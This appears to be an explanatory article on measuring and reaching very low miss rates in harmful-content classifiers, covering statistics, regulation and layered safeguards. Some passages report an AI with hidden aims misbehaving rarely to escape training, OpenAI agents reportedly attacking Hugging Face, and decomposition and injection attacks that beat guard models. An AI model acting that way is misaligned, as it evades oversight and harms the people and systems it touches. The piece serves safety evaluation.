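# Achieving very low miss rates in harmful-content classifiers

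## What a miss rate of one in 100,000 means

A harmful-content classifier is a program that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots, forums and video sites use these classifiers to screen what users write and what the chatbots reply. Each company decides what counts as harmful, which may include instructions for making a weapon, threats against a named person, or signs that a user is planning suicide. Many recent classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, are language models trained for this task.

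A classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores at or above it and lets the rest through. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 flags both emails, while a threshold of 0.95 flags only the first.

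A harmful text that the classifier lets through is a miss, or false negative. A harmless text that it flags is a false alarm, or false positive. Some people want classifiers with a miss rate on the order of one in 100,000, but that figure is ambiguous unless they specify what the 100,000 counts.

### One day of traffic

Suppose a service screens 10 million texts a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 10,000 harmful texts and 9,990,000 harmless ones. Suppose also that the classifier catches 99% of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The day's counts are then as follows.

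| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,900 (catches) | 99,900 (false alarms) | 109,800 |
| Let through | 100 (misses) | 9,890,100 | 9,890,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The usual measures of a classifier all come from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Harmful texts ÷ all texts screened | 0.1% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | Catches ÷ all harmful texts | 99% |
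| Miss rate (false negative rate) | Misses ÷ all harmful texts; one minus recall | 1% |
| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | False alarms ÷ all harmless texts | 1% |
| False omission rate | Misses ÷ all texts let through | about 0.001% |
| Precision | Catches ÷ all flagged texts | 9.0% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 16.5% |
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all texts screened | 99.0% |

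The classifier errs on only 1% of harmless texts, but ten out of every eleven texts it flags are harmless because harmless texts far outnumber harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Precision and F1 therefore depend heavily on prevalence. On a test set that is half harmful, the same classifier would have a precision and F1 score of 99%.

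The counts above assume that every miss is known. A tester has only a sample of labelled texts, so a careful tester reports an upper confidence bound next to the observed miss rate. This bound is the highest true rate that the observed count does not rule out at a stated confidence, here 95%. For the bound to be as low as one miss in 100,000 harmful texts, the classifier must catch every text in a sample of roughly 300,000 labelled harmful texts.

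### Three denominators

The classifier in the example misses 100 harmful texts a day. That is one in 100 of the 10,000 harmful texts, one in 100,000 of the 10 million texts screened, and one in about 98,900 of the texts let through. The operator could therefore truthfully announce today, without improving anything, that the filter misses only one text in 100,000.

A *miss rate* of one in 100,000 is a much stronger claim. With 10,000 harmful texts a day, it allows a tenth of a miss per day, or one miss every ten days. Over a year that comes to about 37 misses, against 36,500 for the filter in the example. The two claims sound alike and differ a thousandfold in what they demand. The factor of a thousand comes from the prevalence, since

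misses per text screened = prevalence × miss rate.

An operator can therefore report a very low miss rate per text screened simply because harm is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a detector needs 98% recall to miss no more than one message in 100,000 screened. At 0.01%, it needs only 90%. If only one text in 100,000 were harmful, the operator could meet the standard with no detector. These prevalence estimates are also uncertain, because OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers for events this rare.

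Rates with other denominators are still useful. Google's *Transparency Report* gives a "violative view rate" for YouTube, an estimate of the share of video views that go to videos breaking the site's rules. YouTube samples views and sends the sampled videos to reviewers. This is a sensible way to estimate how much prohibited material viewers encounter, but it doesn't measure what share of the prohibited videos YouTube caught. Someone worried about a single very dangerous text needs to know the share caught, which only the miss rate (or recall, which is one minus the miss rate) provides.

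The false omission rate is usually close to the miss rate per text screened, because a typical filter lets nearly everything through. The two rates differ more when the filter flags many texts. The same few misses can give quite different rates depending on the denominator. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier trained to catch injuries in stories. Its 2 misses amount to one in about 1,200 injurious texts, one in 50,000 texts screened, and an estimated one in 45,000 texts let through.

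### Why accuracy says almost nothing

Accuracy, the measure most people try first, is not much help when harmful texts are this rare. In the example, the classifier has 99% recall and 99.0% accuracy. If it were switched off and flagged nothing, the 9,990,000 harmless texts would count as correct decisions, the 10,000 harmful ones would count as errors, and accuracy would rise to 99.9%. Google makes the same point about a class that appears 1% of the time, and advises against using accuracy on data this imbalanced.

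Adding more harmful texts to the test set would fix this problem, but accuracy would still not be a good guide to misses. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared safety classifiers that write out their reasoning before answering with the same classifiers answering at once. Reasoning tended to improve accuracy. But when the researchers set the threshold to keep false alarms at or below 1%, a fine-tuned classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. They attribute the drop to reasoning pushing scores toward 0 and 1. A harmless text that the classifier mistakes for a harmful one then scores near 1, and a threshold high enough to let that text through also lets through most of the harmful ones.

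### Fewer misses, more false alarms

An operator can get a miss rate of zero from any classifier by setting the threshold to 0, which makes it flag everything. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate that goes with it. The pair of rates that a given threshold produces on given traffic is the classifier's operating point.

How much does a lower miss rate cost? That depends on how the scores spread out, so the example needs one more assumption. Let the scores of harmless texts, on a suitable scale, form a bell curve, and let the scores of harmful texts form another of the same width. To get a 1% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate at the same threshold, the two curves must sit 4.65 standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold then gives these operating points:

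| Miss rate | Misses per day | False alarm rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.04% | 3,700 |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 99,900 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5.9% | 590,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 17.5% | 1.75 million |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 0.1 | 34.9% | 3.49 million |

At one miss in 100,000 harmful texts, the service would flag more than a third of everything its users write, which is unworkable for most products. Chegini and colleagues note that deployed classifiers often have to keep false alarms below 1%.

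The imaginary classifier in the table also has an extremely good AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the most common summary of performance across thresholds. Google's *Classification* explains that the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example, here a harmful text, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5, a perfect classifier gets 1, and this one gets 0.9995. A classifier with an AUROC this high can still have an unacceptably high false alarm rate at the threshold the operator needs, because the AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless texts, while a very low miss rate depends on the few harmful texts with the lowest scores.

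Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and the published trade-offs are much worse. *Reasoning's Razor* reports that the fine-tuned classifier with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts at its default threshold, where the false alarm rate was 15.3%, but only 13.8% at a false alarm rate of 1%. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports how one guard model performed at different thresholds on 105 requests that a chatbot had answered and the guard should have flagged. The guard caught none of them at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 24% at a rate of 1%, and 68% at a rate of 10%. Further training helped far more than moving the threshold. One retrained version caught 89% at a false alarm rate of 1%, but its miss rate of 11% is still about 11,000 times as high as one in 100,000.

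### A classifier, a definition and a source of text

People often speak of "the" miss rate of a classifier, as one might speak of the weight of a brick. The formal definition shows why this is too quick. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the miss rate of a language model that acts as a classifier as

R(p) = Pr( f(p, x) = 0 | y = 1 ), with (x, y) drawn from π.

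The text is x, and its label y is 1 if the text is malicious and 0 if it is benign. The function f is the model's decision under the instructions p, with 0 for "pass", and π is the source of the labelled texts. R(p) is the probability that the model passes a text from this source, given that the text is malicious. If f, p, π or the rule for assigning y changes, a previously measured miss rate no longer applies.

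A classifier changes when someone rewrites its instructions or moves its threshold and, less visibly, when a company updates a model it depends on. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this last problem for activation probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input instead of the text. The threshold stays fixed while the underlying model changes. The study counts a probe as damaged if its false alarm rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A falling false alarm rate can mean that all scores have dropped, including those of harmful texts. If every score in the bell-curve example fell by one standard deviation, false alarms would drop from 99,900 to about 4,400 a day and misses would rise from 100 to about 920. The AUROC would stay the same because the order of the scores would not change.

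The definition of harm matters just as much. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ. Its strict mode treats these texts as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). *RealGuard* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmarks, switching the largest version from strict to loose mode raised its F1 score on users' requests from 76.46 to 83.72 but lowered its score on models' responses from 81.27 to 79.06. The model was the same in both modes, so the scores changed because of how well its definition of harm matched the one behind each benchmark's labels. Operators also revise their definitions after training. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) examines classifiers whose operator adds a clause that their training did not enforce. In one setting, a correction method brought recall on the new clause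 to within 1.8 percentage points of recall on the old ones, but a gap remained on another dataset, WildGuardMix.

Labels apply the definition of harmful content to each test example, and label errors, meaning labels that are wrong or disputable, are common. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a review of 1,420 apparent classifier failures, of which 731 were mislabelled examples and another 41 were controversial. Label errors are a nuisance at ordinary miss rates, but at one in 100,000 they can far outnumber the real misses. Suppose that a test set contains 100,000 texts marked harmful and that 0.5% of them are harmless. A perfect classifier would let those 500 texts through, and the test would record 500 misses where the target allows one.

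The remaining variable is the source of the text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) varies all of these things in one study, with false alarms limited to 10%. The benchmark includes decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, and injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will process. The figures below are recall.

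| Classifier and definition of harm | Decomposition | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own list of harms | 83% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 4, the benchmark's list | 89% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard | 69% | 24% |

Giving Llama Guard 4 a different list of harms changed its recall by a few points, while switching from decomposition to injection lowered it by more than 30. False alarm rates also depend on the source of the text. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the retrained guard with 89% recall flagged 1% of texts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At the same threshold, it flagged 9.4% of the safe prompts in the XSTest test set, which resemble harmful prompts.

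Real traffic comes from a mix of sources, and the one that is hardest to classify can account for most of the misses. If 100 of the 10,000 harmful texts a day come from people who have learned to word their requests so that the classifier misses half of them, those requests produce 50 misses a day. Even if the classifier catches every other harmful text, its overall miss rate is 0.5%, which is 500 times the target.

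## Who asks for so few misses, and why

The case for extremely low miss rates starts from a multiplication. If people send N harmful texts over some period, and the classifier misses each with probability m, then

expected harmful passes = N × m.

To keep the expected number of passes below one, m must be below 1/N. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to chatbots. A model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will give one harmful answer a day on average. They estimate that language models actually receive billions of queries a day.

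Suppose the traffic is a round two billion messages a day. Some harms are common. If OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts holds for all this traffic, a detector has a million messages a day to catch. Other harms are rare and catastrophic, such as serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Suppose people make 100 of these a year. That number is invented, because nobody outside the companies knows the real one, and the companies may not know it either.

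| | Signs of suicidal thoughts | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Texts to catch per year | 365 million | 100 |
| Miss rate that gives one expected miss per year | 1 in 365 million | 1 in 100 |
| Expected misses per year at a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 | 3,650 | 0.001 |

The formula gives the common harm a far stricter target because there are more attempts at it. But a ceiling of one pass a year is too high for a catastrophe, since nobody would accept one successful request for a biological weapon each year. If an operator tolerates T passes per year and faces N attempts per year, the miss rate must be no higher than T/N. An operator who tolerates one pass in a thousand years and faces 100 attempts a year needs a miss rate of one in 100,000. A very small tolerance can therefore require a target this strict even when there are few attempts.

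If misses are independent, an expected count of one still leaves a 63% chance of at least one miss. Angell and colleagues treat the expected count and this probability as equal, which is a good approximation only when both are small. To keep the chance of any miss to 5%, an operator must reduce the expected count to 0.051, a target about twenty times stricter.

N counts attempts, and one person can make many. Chatbots vary their answers from one run to the next, so asking the same question again is a new attempt. Angell and colleagues asked 313 harmful questions, without trick wording, of five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most predictable answer. Over 10,000 tries per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. These figures are for models without a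 separate filter, but they show how little effort a patient user needs to raise N.

### The argument from high stakes

The researchers who pressed for extreme reliability were mostly thinking about future AI systems, not today's chat filters. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained its injury classifier as a small stand-in for the problem of making those future systems extremely reliable. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), suggested a project along these lines.

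Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, explained the reasoning to Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He credits Christiano with splitting the alignment problem into two difficulties. The first is that people may be unable to tell whether a powerful system's action was good. The second is that, even when they can tell, judging an action may take a team of people or many runs of an AI system, which is too much work to repeat for every action once the system is in use. The trained system must therefore get things right every time, or very nearly, because a few bad actions could cause an irreversible catastrophe. One response to the second difficulty is a classifier that imitates this judgement with much less work, but the classifier must then be as reliable as the system it guards was supposed to be.

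Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions in deployment. If a system fails once in 10 million outputs, a check of 50,000 has a 0.5% chance of finding a failure, while 300 million outputs in deployment would contain about 30. In the interview, Ziegler worried that a system with hidden aims could deliberately misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably never reveal it. It could also wait for a situation unlike anything in training. Reliability on ordinary text doesn't protect against that, so the project also tested its classifier against people trying to fool it.

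Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines, and a miss rate of one in 100,000 is five nines of recall. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) described the aim as "some number of nines of reliability" and said he was unsure how many. He suggested that the goal might be enough nines to force the team to do something novel, which is a sensible target for a research project but not a safety requirement. The team's first practical goal, which had no number, was a classifier good enough that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury. The classifier could reject harmless completions by mistake, provided that the stories did not become much worse.

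The high-stakes argument is therefore a better reason to lower miss rates than to aim for any particular rate. Its proponents also acknowledge that its scope is limited. When asked how low the risk should be, Ziegler said that AI systems must never put humanity in an irrecoverable situation, but that failures people can recover from might be tolerable at some low rate. Most of what harmful-content classifiers screen for today is of the recoverable kind.

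### A comparison with safety engineering

Other industries have had to turn severity into a number. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers devices such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical reactor. It sorts them into four safety integrity levels. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a band of failure probabilities:

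| Safety integrity level | Average probability of dangerous failure when called upon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers derive the level from how often the danger will arise, how bad an accident would be, and how often they could tolerate one. Suppose the pressure in a tank will exceed its safe limit once in ten years, an explosion would kill several workers, and the company tolerates one such explosion in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 1,000 times it has to act, which is the border between levels 2 and 3. This calculation uses the earlier formula for expected passes, solved for the failure rate. Worse accidents get a smaller tolerance and so a stricter target.

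One in 100,000 is the lower limit of the strictest band and the lowest failure probability that the standard allows engineers to claim for a single system of this type. Anyone who wants a text classifier with that miss rate is asking for the highest reliability that the standard allows anyone to claim for a reactor shutdown system.

The reasoning from severity to target applies well to text classifiers, but the numerical bands do not. For systems that must act more than once a year, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead, and level 1, the most lenient, requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. A detector that receives a million relevant messages a day and misses one in 100,000 will miss one every 2.4 hours on average. If every such miss were a dangerous failure, the detector would exceed the level 1 limit by a factor of about 40,000.

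A deeper mismatch is that the probabilities in IEC 61508 describe random hardware faults, such as a sticking valve, while a classifier's misses are mostly like software faults, which recur whenever the same conditions recur. For software faults, the standard prescribes methods of development and testing instead of a failure probability. A text that gets past a classifier today will get past it tomorrow if nobody changes the classifier. Unlike a valve, a classifier also faces people who are trying to defeat it, and they can reuse and share any wording that works. The engineer can estimate both factors in the formula from past records, but the operator of a classifier can't safely assume that either will stay constant.

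### What laws and company policies require

Regulators and AI companies have so far mostly asked for measurement, reporting and judgement, without fixing a maximum miss rate.

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes closest to addressing miss rates. Article 15 requires online services that moderate content, except small firms, to publish reports at least once a year. If they use automated moderation, the reports must include indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report twice a year and to break these indicators down by official EU language, which is useful because a classifier may work much better in English than in Maltese. These reporting rules don't limit the error rate, so a platform can comply by reporting a very high one.

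The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, concerns the companies that build the most capable models. Companies can sign it voluntarily as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories of its safety chapter must define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, leave a safety margin, and use safeguards that withstand deliberate attack. The code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of such a safeguard. It does not set a miss rate for the filters, and each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

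Of the developers, OpenAI has come closest to asking for a number. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers what the company calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI commits to identifying a measure of efficacy and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard against such harm, but the framework does not specify the thresholds. It lists possible evidence, including tests of the precision and recall of monitoring systems, the time needed to fix a new jailbreak, and the resources that testers needed to succeed. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

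AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance is enough. The objection is fair, because under this wording one advisory group could accept 95% recall and another could insist on 99.999%. The wording may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the company's critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities.

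Anthropic's approach has moved further towards case-by-case argument. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required tests showing that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to extract dangerous help *consistently*, so a filter can pass while missing the occasional request. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies on a published safety roadmap and on Risk Reports, with provisions for external review. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly calls for a "safety case", a structured argument that the company has reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level, but sets no maximum miss rate for a classifier.

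GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If regulators build on documents that leave the acceptable error rate to the developer, there is little reason to expect the laws to set one.

### The case against extreme targets

Many operators first decide how many false alarms they can handle, then set the threshold to match and accept the resulting miss rate. At two billion messages a day, a false alarm rate of 1% produces 20 million false alarms a day. If a person spent one minute on each, the operator would need about 42,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would still require more than 4,000.

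The bell-curve classifier described earlier, with its 10 million texts a day, shows how quickly the price of avoiding a miss rises:

| Change in miss rate | Misses avoided per day | Extra false alarms per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 90 | about 5,400 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 9 | about 129,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 0.9 | about 1.9 million |

The last step is worth taking only if a miss is about two million times as bad as a false alarm. Spam and rude comments come nowhere near that ratio, since blocking two million innocent messages to stop one insult would do far more harm than the insult. The ratio is at least arguable for a text that supplies the missing step in a weapon capable of killing thousands, though the expected harm is the number of deaths multiplied by the probability that the reader would have built and used the weapon.

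The ratio also depends on what happens after a false alarm. Redwood's filter could reject about a quarter of harmless completions with little loss of quality, because the story generator wrote another one. A nurse who asks about a fatal dose and gets a refusal is left without an answer. Very low miss rates are therefore most practical where software can easily replace the rejected text.

A second objection is that operators can often recover from misses. AI Lab Watch regards biological, chemical and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company offers a model only through its own servers. It argues that small-scale misuse will probably come first, and that the company can withdraw the model once it notices. OpenAI allows for a similar claim, that monitoring may be enough to stop malicious users before their misuse reaches an unacceptable scale.

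Suppose that a harmful project takes five exchanges with a chatbot, and that the operator bans a user at the first flagged message. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful messages independently, the chance that all five get through is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A filter that does badly on single messages would then still meet the target for whole projects. But this result depends almost entirely on the misses being independent, and a user who has found one wording that gets through may get all five messages through with it. The calculation also assumes that the ban comes before the fifth answer and that the user cannot return with a new account.

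The argument also does not cover every harm. One of OpenAI's criteria for the risks it tracks most closely is that the damage would be immediate, or impossible to remedy once it had begun. If a single answer is enough to cause such damage, catching the user's next message does not help.

### Dividing a target among several barriers

A classifier is rarely the only safeguard against a harmful request. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert. The company had recently concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from outside systems) alone, after its AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

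Return to the 100 attempts a year to get help with a biological weapon, and the tolerance of one pass in a thousand years. The barriers *together* may let through one attempt in 100,000. An operator could divide that target as follows:

| Barrier | Share of the attempts reaching it that get past |
|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses | 1 in 20 |
| A classifier blocks the exchange | 1 in 100 |
| Investigators stop the user in time | 1 in 50 |
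| All three | 1 in 100,000 |

Under this division, the classifier's miss rate can be as high as 1%, a thousand times the overall target. Chemical engineers routinely divide the required risk reduction among protective layers in this way.

The middle row hides a difficulty, though. The classifier's 1% must hold for the requests that the chatbot has *already failed to refuse*, and these may be the very requests that are hardest to recognise. In symbols, the operator needs

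P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed).

The middle row should use the miss rate on harmful requests that the chatbot answers, rather than on harmful requests in general. The guard model mentioned earlier missed 76% of the harmful requests that a chatbot had answered, at a false alarm rate of 1%. With 76% in the middle row and the other two rows unchanged, about one attempt in 1,300 gets past all three barriers. That is one every 13 years, while the operator had planned for one every thousand years.

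## How many labelled examples it takes to show a low miss rate

An operator might set a target miss rate of 1% for a classifier that is one barrier among several, or one in 100,000 for one that is the only filter. The operator then has to show that the classifier meets the target, most directly by collecting harmful texts, running the classifier on them and counting the misses.

### A test with no misses

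Let the classifier's true miss rate be p, and let the tester draw n harmful texts independently from the traffic of interest. The classifier catches each text with probability 1 − p, so it catches all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which such a clean result has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in 3/n is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Setting 3/n equal to one in 100,000 gives n = 300,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a 6% rate for it.

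The bound means that a classifier with a miss rate of one in 100,000 or worse would pass this test at most 5% of the time. If a hundred companies submitted classifiers with exactly that miss rate, about five would pass. The bound does not mean that a classifier that passes has a 95% probability of having a miss rate below one in 100,000.

The tester has to start from some belief about the miss rate to put a probability on future misses. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives this probability for an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the observer should give it a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. By the same formula, a classifier that has caught 300,000 harmful texts in a row has an even chance of missing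 at least one of the next 300,000. The service in the earlier example, with 10,000 harmful texts a day, would receive that many in a month.

### When the classifier misses one or two

The formula extends to tests with misses. If the classifier misses k of n texts, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k.

The left side is the chance of seeing k misses or fewer. The result is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which statisticians call exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a bell-curve approximation. The usual approximation, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here. With no misses, the standard error is zero, so the approximation gives a miss rate of exactly zero, even after a single text.

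These are the numbers of harmful texts needed to bring the exact bound down to each target, rounded to three figures:

| Target miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |

Redwood's injury classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious texts, which gives an upper bound of about one in 390 on its miss rate. Many statistics programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. After a test on n texts with no misses, the upper end of that interval is about 3.7/n, so a tester who uses it needs about 369,000 texts for the strictest target.

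The table protects the public from bad classifiers, but it is hard on good ones. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, distinguish the risk of accepting a bad system from the risk of rejecting a good one. The tests in the bottom row hold the risk of acceptance to 5% for a classifier exactly at the target. Their risk of rejection is much higher:

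| Test | Chance of failing if the true rate is 1 in 200,000 | Chance of failing if it is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 texts, no misses allowed | 78% | 26% |
| 474,000 texts, one allowed | 69% | 8% |
| 630,000 texts, two allowed | 61% | 3% |

A classifier with half the target miss rate will probably fail each of the three tests, and one with a tenth of the target rate will still fail the smallest test about a quarter of the time. To have a fair chance of passing, a developer needs to build a classifier much better than the target or use a larger test.

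The tester must also choose the test in advance. Suppose a team plans for 300,000 texts but would extend the sample to 474,000 if it saw one miss, to try to pass under the second rule. A classifier exactly at the target would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that rate again.

If the classifier is repaired after a miss, the count of examples without a miss has to start again, because retraining on the missed text can change the classifier's scores on any other text. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is another long run without failures. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the common faults tend to show up first. In one command and control system they describe, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold, from 289 to 1,054 units,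 as engineers fixed faults, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold.

### From harmful texts to labelled traffic

The sample sizes so far count only harmful texts, and nobody knows which texts are harmful until someone has labelled them. If the tester draws at random from the traffic, the number of texts to label is the number of harmful texts needed divided by the prevalence. Redwood's team put the price of 30,000 labels at about $10,000, or 33 cents each. At that price, 300,000 harmful texts cost:

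| Prevalence | Texts to label | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (Redwood's test set) | 12.5 million | $4.2 million |
| 0.1% (the example service) | 300 million | $100 million |
| 0.05% (OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal thoughts) | 600 million | $200 million |
| 0.01% | 3 billion | $1 billion |

A large AI company could afford to spend four million dollars on a test, but spending a billion to test one version of one classifier is unrealistic. For the rarest harms, the obstacle is a shortage of examples rather than money. If there are 100 attempts a year to get help with a biological weapon, the operator would need 3,000 years of traffic to collect enough of them.

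The price is also optimistic, because Redwood's labellers only had to say whether a character in a story got hurt, which most adults can do. Judging whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon takes an expert. If an expert is paid $100 an hour and takes three minutes per text, each label costs $5, and the labels in the first row of the table would cost about $63 million.

Searching the traffic for harmful texts, instead of sampling at random, works well for training data but biases a test set. Ziegler and colleagues found many injuries for their training set with rules such as looking for "sliced" near a word like "sword" and away from words like "bread". But such a search finds texts that look harmful, which a classifier is also likely to catch, and overlooks the veiled ones that the classifier is likely to miss. The team therefore collected its test set without selecting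 for injuries. Some sampling methods reduce the number of labels needed without introducing this bias, but they require further assumptions.

### What label errors do to the count

All of these figures assume correct labels. Harmless texts are so numerous in random traffic that, even if only a tiny fraction are mislabelled as harmful, these errors can outnumber the real misses.

If 2% of 100,000 texts are harmful and labellers wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful, the test set contains 2,000 harmful texts and 98 harmless ones. A perfect classifier lets the 98 through, and they are counted as misses, giving it an apparent miss rate of 4.7%. When the labellers' error rate is small compared with the prevalence of harmful texts, a perfect classifier's apparent miss rate is roughly the error rate divided by the prevalence. To keep it below one in 100,000 at 2% prevalence, the labellers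 could wrongly mark only about one in five million harmless texts.

The opposite error, marking a harmful text as harmless, is likely to make the measured miss rate too low. A tired labeller may overlook the same euphemism as the classifier, and the miss is then not counted. If labellers overlook nine in ten of the texts that the classifier misses, the measured miss rate is about a tenth of the true one. Errors made at random would have little effect on the rate, since they would remove catches and misses in the same proportion.

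The rate at which two careful labellers disagree gives some indication of how often they err. Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each of their 100,033 test texts and sent disagreements to a more trusted auditor. The pairs disagreed on 391 texts, or 0.39%. They disagreed on 10.2% of the texts that people had written to fool the classifier, which matter most to an operator who expects attackers.

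How well this double labelling removed errors depends on why the labellers disagreed. If they made independent slips, the 0.39% disagreement rate implies that each labeller mislabelled about 0.2% of texts. If the auditor slipped equally often, a wrong label would survive on one text in 87,000, or about one text in the whole set. A single wrong label among the 2,447 texts marked injurious would give a perfect classifier an apparent miss rate about 40 times the target of one in 100,000.

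The other possibility is that the labellers were reliable except on a pool of 782 borderline texts, which each person in effect labelled by coin toss. The pairs would again disagree on about 391 texts. But the final labels for the whole pool would also be coin tosses, so about 391 borderline texts would enter the test set labelled as injurious, making up 16% of all texts with that label. The disagreement rate would be about the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one occurred.

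Experience with software suggests that independent slips are the less likely explanation. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written to the same specification, processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same surely holds for people reading ambiguous stories.

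The misses also suggest that some labels were unreliable. Redwood's four classifiers missed four different texts in total, and the researchers judged only one of these "clearly injurious". In another, someone tells a character that he didn't look so good last time, which could mean that he had been hurt, ill or drunk. The labellers had to answer yes or no, because a misunderstanding with the labelling company left them without an "unsure" option. In the 2026 *HaloGuard 1.0* review, just over half of the apparent failures were mislabelled examples, which suggests that newer safety datasets still have this problem.

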